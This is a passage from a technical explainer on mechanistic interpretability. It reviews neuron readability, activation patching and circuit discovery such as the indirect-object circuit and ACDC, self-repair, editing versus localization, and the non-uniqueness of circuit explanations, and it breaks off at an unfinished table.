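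*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) shows how far leakage can go. A model scored handwritten digits on only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. From these scores, a second model could tell odd digits from even ones with accuracy well above chance, even for digits that were neither 4 nor 5. A requirement linked to a neuron that produces such a score would also be linked to information that the neuron's label doesn't describe.

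Rounding every score to 0 or 1 closes this route. So does training f on the correct concepts instead of the scores from g, because training then no longer rewards g for adding information. Both methods tend to reduce accuracy, particularly if the list of concepts is incomplete. In the bird experiment, separate training reduced accuracy from about 80 percent to 76 percent, so some of the original accuracy may have come from information that was not in the concepts.

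In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers forced most weights to be zero throughout training so that each neuron had only a few connections, without assigning meanings to the neurons. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This restriction makes it harder to store a feature across many neurons, which requires many connections.

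The models learned to continue Python programs, in which quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) lists four first-layer neurons that the OpenAI researchers identified as doing this job. One responds to both single and double marks, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, a third combines these two roles, and the fourth detects single marks. In the same paper, an automated search of one of these models found neurons that marked each of 16 categories of text. Their effects were often ten times larger than those of sparse autoencoder latents.

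In the sparse model, the circuit of parts needed for a task was on average about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. At a fixed size, a sparser model predicts text less well. A larger model can make up for this, but according to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same capability. The researchers also had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is a small number even for image recognition. Even in this sparse network, closing a quotation correctly takes several neurons and an attention head, so no single neuron matches the property.

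### Whether the neurons were readable all along

Sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse training both rest on the assumption that ordinary neurons are hard to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, challenged this assumption in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish it as one of the researchers who first presented the cat-and-car neuron as a mixture of unrelated things. He now argues that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car have in common. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it.

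Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends from one meaning to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". For InceptionV1, he blames the architecture. When he trained a version with ordinary modern improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

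He also estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with positive and negative activations has two. Another 7 percent or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The commentary *I Can See Everything* warns that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, using the same model as in 2023. Cammarata now reckons that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, though the tools and the people's judgement have changed since then.

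Cammarata concedes that the percentages vary with the threshold for weak activations and with how broadly one defines a neuron's job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

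Those objections came before Goodfire published its measurements in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. The team also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Given only the description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That model also predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and these predictions repaired 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most such a repair could achieve.

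This test is harder than asking whether a description sounds plausible, and it makes it hard to argue that neurons are generally unreadable. But it applies mainly to strong activations, and telling a passage from random text is fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Research outside Goodfire supports parts of the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the latents of sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which imitate what a layer does instead of reconstructing its activations, and argues that many of their learned features are "neurons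 in disguise". It also notes that learned features have scored as more interpretable than neurons on standard evaluations.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models tested, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. These results are compatible with the claim that each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test, but they mean that a complete explanation of one token in a large model could involve hundreds of thousands of readable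 neurons.

Even when a neuron has only one function, a property may not have a neuron to itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a language model's output instead of only at what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one function, judged by its output, but the model uses it to answer at least two kinds of question, so a requirement about either kind would involve a neuron that is also needed for the other.

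Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can interpret individual neurons even though the fact is spread across many of them, just as the distance in the earlier two-neuron network was spread across both neurons.

A pedestrian detector could contain a neuron that responds only to V shapes, but no requirement would mention V shapes. The neuron might help the detector recognise a coat collar, a traffic cone and the front of a car, and so contribute to several requirements without fulfilling any of them alone. The Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, because its effect can depend on which other neurons are active. A label based on what activates the neuron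 doesn't establish that effect. Someone would have to change the neuron's activation and see how the output changes.

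## Locating internal parts by intervention

Researchers learn how a component affects the output by changing its activation while the network runs. Most of these experiments use language models, because replacing one name in a sentence without changing anything else is much easier than doing the same with a pedestrian in a photograph.

### From removing a part to copying its activation

A researcher who ablates a component has to replace its output with some other value. Suppose a neuron's activation *a* is always between 9 and 11, with an average of 10, and a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, 10 − *a*). In normal use, the second neuron's output never exceeds 1.

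- Zero ablation sets *a* to 0. The second neuron jumps to 10, far outside its normal range.
- Mean ablation sets *a* to its average of 10, and the second neuron goes to 0.
- Resample ablation takes *a* from another input. If that value is 9.5, the second neuron goes to 0.5.

Activation patching turns the last of these into a controlled comparison. It needs a clean input, on which the network shows the behaviour, and a corrupted input that differs only in the relevant detail. For example, the clean input could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted one the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to". The researcher then does three runs:

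1. Run the network on the clean input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one and let the later layers recalculate.

The usual score is a difference between logits, the raw numbers from which a language model calculates the probability of each possible next word. If the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John", "Mary" is e³, or about 20, times as probable. Suppose the score is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Then

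normalised patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

Patching this one activation restores three quarters of the difference. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. The effects of different components need not add up to 1. For example, if component A influences the output only through component B, and nothing else influences the output, patching either one gives an effect of 1. Copying activations the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether a component is necessary rather than sufficient.

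### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used such interventions to look for a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The model's task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with the indirect object, the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, with an average score of 3.56.

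Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced each head's activation with one from a sentence containing three different names, but only along the direct path from that head to the output, so that no other head reacted to the change. They call this path patching. It picked out a few heads in the last layers. The researchers then looked for the earlier heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads of seven kinds:

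| Heads | Number | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" occurs twice and mark the position of the first one |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the attention of later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
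| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

They also tested some of these jobs separately. For each name mover, they calculated what the head would add to the output if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

Three further tests concerned the circuit as a whole:

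- **Faithfulness.** Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation. The circuit kept 87 percent of the model's score. They took the averages from sentences with three different names, because in the task's own sentences one name always occurs twice, and an average over those would have preserved this clue.
- **Completeness.** If someone removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the two scores should stay close. They did when the researchers removed random sets or whole kinds of head. But a deliberate search for the worst sets found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score.
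- **Minimality.** Each head should make a difference once certain others are gone. All of them did, although for some the difference was only about 1 percent of the original score.

The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the completeness test. It also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the model's MLP layers, which contain its ordinary neurons, in place when they tested the circuit. When they instead removed every MLP layer except the first, the model could no longer do the task.

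Still, the circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a failure. If the heads work by finding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should disrupt them. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model favoured the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence was about John, whose name was already repeated, it did so 0.4 percent of the time. Someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, as Wang and colleagues admit, but the successful prediction is better evidence than another score on the original sentences would be.

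The task remains a common benchmark for new methods. For instance, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study what goes wrong inside GPT-2 small when the model fails. The paper reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent, which is not comparable with the 99.3 percent above because the higher figure only compares the two names with each other.

### Automating the search

Finding the 26 heads took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote a program, ACDC, that does the patching. A researcher still has to choose the task, the clean and corrupted inputs, and the size of the parts. ACDC then treats the network as a graph of components and connections, and prunes it:

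1. Start at the output and take one of the connections leading into it.
2. Replace the signal on that connection with its value for the corrupted input, and measure how far the output probabilities now are from those of the intact network.
3. If this distance has grown by less than a chosen threshold, cut the connection for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Do the same for the other connections, then move back to the earlier components and repeat.

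One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. This suggests that ACDC adds few false connections, provided that the manual circuit is right. Another manual circuit used to check ACDC's results, the indirect-object circuit, had failed one of the tests used to validate it.

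ACDC can be expected to miss backup units. If the output is the maximum of two equal units, ACDC discards the first connection it tests and then has to keep the second. The order of testing alone determines which unit ends up in the circuit, and Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed their results.

The choice of replacement matters too. On two tiny networks built to carry out a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Zero was the worst choice in the two-neuron example above, so no replacement is a safe default.

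Large networks also make exact patching expensive. According to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, an exact score for every connection takes two runs per connection and input. With 32,000 connections and 100 inputs, that is 6.4 million runs. Researchers therefore often use edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect from gradients:

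estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the score

Like a gradient attribution, this estimate is 0 if the output is flat around the clean value, even if substituting the corrupted value would change the output. Newer versions average the gradient over several points between the two values, much as Integrated Gradients does.

### Other components can make up for the loss

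When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads copied the name instead. An engineer judging by this ablation would have concluded that the name movers barely mattered. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training caused this backup behavior, since dropout favors networks that still work when some of their parts are missing.

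McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion weights that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, they ablated one layer at a time and compared its direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes once the later layers have reacted to the ablation. In the middle layers, these reactions made up for about 70 percent of the lost direct effect.

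Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a special task, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Self-repair is the head's direct effect minus the drop in the answer's logit when the head is removed. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit drops by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the answer's logit rose after the ablation.

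Not all of this is the work of backups. Rushing and Nanda identified two other mechanisms:

- Before the output, a transformer adds up what its layers have contributed and divides the total by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the division magnifies the rest. Suppose the answer's logit is 10, of which one head supplies 0.5, and removing the head magnifies everything else by 2 percent. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69. More than a third of the loss has disappeared, although nothing has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda estimate, roughly, that this offsets 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.
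- Some later neurons partly cancel what earlier components contribute. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

Searching for circuits can still work despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when later layers make up for part of the effect of removing them. A researcher may still wrongly include or leave out components near the cut-off.

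McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that has the effect in the intact network is responsible, or the parts that compensate when that layer is removed. As with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, the answer depends on what we record. If we record only which heads are present, both the name mover and its backup have some responsibility. If we also record which head copied the name in this run, only the name mover does.

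More recent work suggests that components also counteract each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured what each layer adds to the running total of activations. It found that the contributions of neighbouring layers often partly oppose each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If two contributions are equal in size, the second then cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern developed during training and appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so the standard example of a circuit comes from a model that lacks a common feature of later ones.

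### Where a fact is and where an edit works

People often want to locate a behaviour so they can change it. Researchers use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to try to find where a language model stores a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which in one model lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time and measure how much of the probability returns. Editing methods such as ROME change the weights of one layer so that the model gives a different answer, and their inventors used causal tracing to decide which layers to edit.

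In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing results help in choosing which layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and compared each layer's tracing effect with the success of an edit to that layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, the usual choice for the editing method ROME, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

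The correlation may be weak partly because ROME rarely fails. Its average success was above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similarly weak correlations with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They then designed an edit to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, by training the model to give the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing slightly predicted the success of these edits, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose one.

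An edit can succeed at a part of the network that tracing does not identify, even when the tracing is correct. Suppose a network's output is h₁ + h₂, and for some input h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0. Patching correctly credits h₁ with the whole output, yet adding 2 to h₂ changes the output to 5. Tracing is meant to find the parts that produce the current answer, whereas an edit can work at any part that can override that answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited part was responsible for the original behaviour.

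### Patches that open an unused route

Because internal features often spread over many neurons, researchers also patch single directions in activation space and leave the rest of the activations alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can have exactly the expected effect through a route that the network never normally uses. Their simplest example has three hidden units:

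h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The output equals x, and all of it comes through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 3, which gives the hidden activations (3, 0, 3), and patches in the activations for the input 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two inputs' activations differ by 2 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. The patch splits this difference evenly between the two units, adding 1 to each, which gives (4, 1, 3). The output is 2 · 1 + 3 = 5, the same as for the input 5. The researcher could conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, although the patch did not change h₃.

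Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object task, the S-inhibition heads pass on which of the first two names to avoid. An optimisation program searched for a direction that carries this information in two places, a layer of neurons that plays little part in the circuit and the running total of activations after that layer. The researchers patched each direction between sentences with the names in opposite order. Then they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output through the next set of weights, and patched again:

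| What they patched | Average fall in the score | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means the average score favoured the wrong name after patching. Patching one direction in the layer had a large effect, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly improved the score. Removing the part of the direction that could not have influenced the output by itself eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the running total kept nearly all of its effect under the same check, so the check can also support a claim about location.

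Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of this, noting that a different set of axes for the hidden layer of the three-unit network would make the "illusory" direction the genuine one. They argue that this defence fails for the direction in GPT-2 small, since the new axes would have to mix activations from different components. Whether or not the effect is called an illusion, the table shows that a successful patch needs a second test before anyone can use it as evidence for a location.

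The example may also explain the editing results. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of edit ROME makes. An edit can therefore succeed by activating an unused pathway in a layer, whether or not that layer stored the fact.

### How much the result depends on the experiment

A circuit usually rests on scores averaged over a sample of inputs. Méloux and colleagues (2026) studied how much these scores and the resulting circuits would change if someone repeated the work. For two tasks in GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of every connection on every input. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, and with edge attribution patching it was often larger than the mean.

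The first of these figures does not necessarily indicate measurement error, because a connection can matter more in one sentence than in another. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 inputs has a standard error of only 5 percent of the mean, so a strong connection should stay in the circuit. Weak connections near the threshold can easily drop out, particularly when the scores are noisy estimates.

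To see how much this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from each dataset, with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three models. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72 percent of their connections. The index was higher, about 0.8, when they generated new datasets or reworded the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 repeated samples, well above the 0.56 average.

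The settings of the search made even more difference. On the task with years, the researchers compared seven versions of the method in a small Llama model. One circuit had an index of only 0.086 with the most typical of the seven, although both disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of inputs. On the indirect-object task, the seven circuits also differed greatly, but each disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of inputs. Because these circuits did not work, their differences are weak evidence about whether a working circuit would be stable.

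Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure counts vital and marginal connections equally, even though a circuit could keep its vital connections while its marginal ones change. They tested mainly one family of search methods, but any method that averages over a sample and then applies a cut-off can turn a small change in a score into a different circuit.

The choice of ablation method can reverse a result. Rushing and Nanda found that setting the output of one head in the last attention layer of a small model to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct word, even though the head had been supporting that word. This happens because the model divides by the size of the running total, which zero ablation changes more than the other methods do. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

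### Graphs for single prompts

In March 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* extended this kind of analysis from heads to learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers replaced the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. They drew a separate attribution graph for each prompt, showing how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer. They then checked parts of the graph by intervening in the original model.

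In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a route from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because changing an intermediate step changed the answer to match.

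Patrawala and colleagues point out that a feature found in one layer's output may be gone after the next layer corrects it. They also note that transcoders spanning several layers are better suited to handling such corrections than sparse autoencoders.

Anthropic reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The researchers relied on their own judgement for that estimate rather than a fixed test. Each graph also contains error terms for activity the transcoder missed, and it treats attention patterns as fixed, so it cannot show why a head attended to one word rather than another. A requirement that the model name the right capital would cover every city, but a graph for the Dallas prompt does not establish that the model finds the answer the same way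 for other cities.

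## Whether a located part is the only correct answer

Even if a circuit passes every test that researchers set for it, other circuits might pass too. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. For example, if we know only that a + b = 5, we cannot identify a.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation of a neural network identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards for a given behaviour. Two explanations at different levels of detail can both be right, so the paper counts explanations as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour by the same method but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

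### Two algorithms in one network

Consider exclusive or (XOR), which gives "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The earlier two-neuron network already computes it, because the distance between two inputs that are each 0 or 1 is 1 only when they differ. We can add two more neurons that compute it in another way:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)
h₂ = max(0, b − a)
h₃ = max(0, a + b)
h₄ = max(0, a + b − 1)
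output = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄

An output above 0.5 means "yes".

| a, b | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2h₄ | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons h₁ and h₂ together detect "a without b, or b without a", while h₃ and h₄ detect "at least one, but not both". Either pair gives the right answer without the other, so two researchers could each report a different pair as the circuit, and both circuits would have perfect scores. Six of the 16 possible sets of hidden neurons give the right answer for every input.

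### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations of their behavior. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. The researchers searched it for explanations in two ways.

They first looked for circuits by deleting neurons and connections in every possible combination and keeping the circuits that still computed XOR without error. They then listed the ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate such as AND or OR. A reading had to be consistent, meaning that each neuron's activation always matched its gate's output for the values of the neurons before it.

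They then started from algorithms, writing down two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. A match was perfect only if copying those neurons' activations from one run into another changed the network's output exactly as copying the step's value would change the formula's result.

| What might have been unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 perfect circuits |
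| The reading of a given circuit | 535.8 consistent readings per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Perfect matches for both formulas |
| The location of a given algorithm | 159 perfect matches for the two formulas together |

This single network therefore had 45,543 explanations from the first search and 159 from the second.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. The figures for the first search are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network. No network had exactly one reading of exactly one circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the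 reason there are so many.

Some of these explanations are nearly the same, so the totals exaggerate the number of different explanations. In another XOR network, four of the 56 formulas tested had perfect matches, but two of the four use the same neurons with opposite labels. One labels them "at least one" and "not both", and the other "neither" and "both". Two readings of one circuit give the output neuron different gates, but these gates would disagree only for a combination of values that never occurs. Other alternatives were real, such as two separate neurons that could each stand for "at least one", and one real alternative is enough to make an explanation non-unique.

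Large networks are harder to check for the same problem because nobody can list all their circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. However, the layers they searched had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about layers with thousands.

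### Different circuits for the same copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found many circuits for continuing a repeated sequence in pretrained language models, but only one way of doing the task. After "A B C D", some other text and "A B C", the model should write "D". The researchers used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training text, and added a control that sampled tokens from the whole range. They ran ACDC, the automated search described earlier, three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

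Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and that those for rare tokens were consistently larger. These differences don't show that the models copy rare tokens in a special way, because when the researchers tested each circuit on the other bands, the connections that seemed specific to one band helped on the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within the same band also produced different circuits that did the same job. The researchers suggest that ACDC draws from an equivalence class of interchangeable circuits.

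A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules: copy from the prompt when given one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from memory when given another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the researchers' method detected the difference. The method could still miss an advantage on the original band smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. It also does not cover specialisation among features within a single component.

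When scoring a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing connections of its components, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore look like a sufficient explanation even when the connections it lists would fail by themselves.

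### Groups of neurons that can replace each other

In Goodfire's essay on readable neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When the researchers removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a group needs and whether other neurons would work as well. Yavuz used smaller models and new groups of 12 neurons, so the study did not test Goodfire's group. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 (2¹²) subsets, and Yavuz tested them all.

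The main experiment used two-step questions, such as finding Simba from the name of the film and then Scar from Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone into a run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect. The smallest subset that could cause the switch had one to eight neurons, depending on the question and model.

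In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause the switch. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the boundary between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. It is plausible, though, because overturning a weak preference takes fewer neurons.

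Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the model's preference for the right answer, typically by 85 to 92 percent, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer. Because there may be many more ways to disrupt an answer than to produce it, these subsets are not necessarily alternative places where the model stores "Simba".

A separate experiment on capital cities shows how the choice of ablation can change the conclusion. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct city by 27 percent, with similar effects on reworded and new questions. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, the preference hardly changed.

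The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of about 2.5 and a typical deviation from their average of only 0.12. The neurons therefore behaved much like a bias, a constant that the rest of the network relies on. Zeroing them removes the constant, whereas resampling replaces it with almost the same number. The model needs these neurons to answer well, but there is no evidence that they carry information about which city is correct. Both ablations gave accurate results, but an engineer who reported only the zeroing result could easily mistake these neurons for the place where the model finds the capital of France.

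### Why retraining moves a function to other units

Even if a network has only one sufficient set of units, the next version may use different ones. One reason is that the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. In the two-neuron network, we can swap h₁ and h₂ along with all their weights, and the output is still their sum. If we reorder the neurons in any hidden layer, and reorder the weights going into and out of them to match, the network computes the same function. Mathematicians call this a permutation symmetry. A layer of n neurons has n! orders, so three neurons have 6, and the number for 512 neurons has 1,167 digits. We can also swap attention heads in the same layer, because the model adds up their contributions.

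Training does not favour any of these orders, because the weights of all the neurons in a layer normally start as random draws from the same distribution and follow the same update rule. If two neurons had started with each other's weights, each would have ended up doing what the other does now. We therefore cannot use what neuron 17 does in one network to infer what neuron 17 does in a network trained from a different random start.

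If this were the only change, engineers could compare activations in the old and new networks, work out which neurons correspond and update their records. But retraining can also change how many units a function needs. In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to tell whether they had read an odd number of 1s. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and store what they have read in hidden units, and each of these networks had six. All 30 were 100 percent accurate.

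To find the units that carried this information, He and colleagues had each network read two different beginnings of a sequence. They copied the activations of some units from one run into the other, then let the network read the same ending. If those units carried the information, the answer would match the beginning from which the activations were copied. The smallest set of units that produced this match more than 90 percent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Differences in the order of the units cannot explain these different sizes, because reordering units does not change how many are in a set.

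They did a similar experiment on five versions of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seed. The task was the one about Mary, John and the drink. He and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads at the last word from a sentence that repeated the other name, and checked whether the model now preferred the other answer. They tried all 10,296 pairs of heads in each model. Only one pair per model worked more than 90 percent of the time:

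| Random seed | First head | Second head | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
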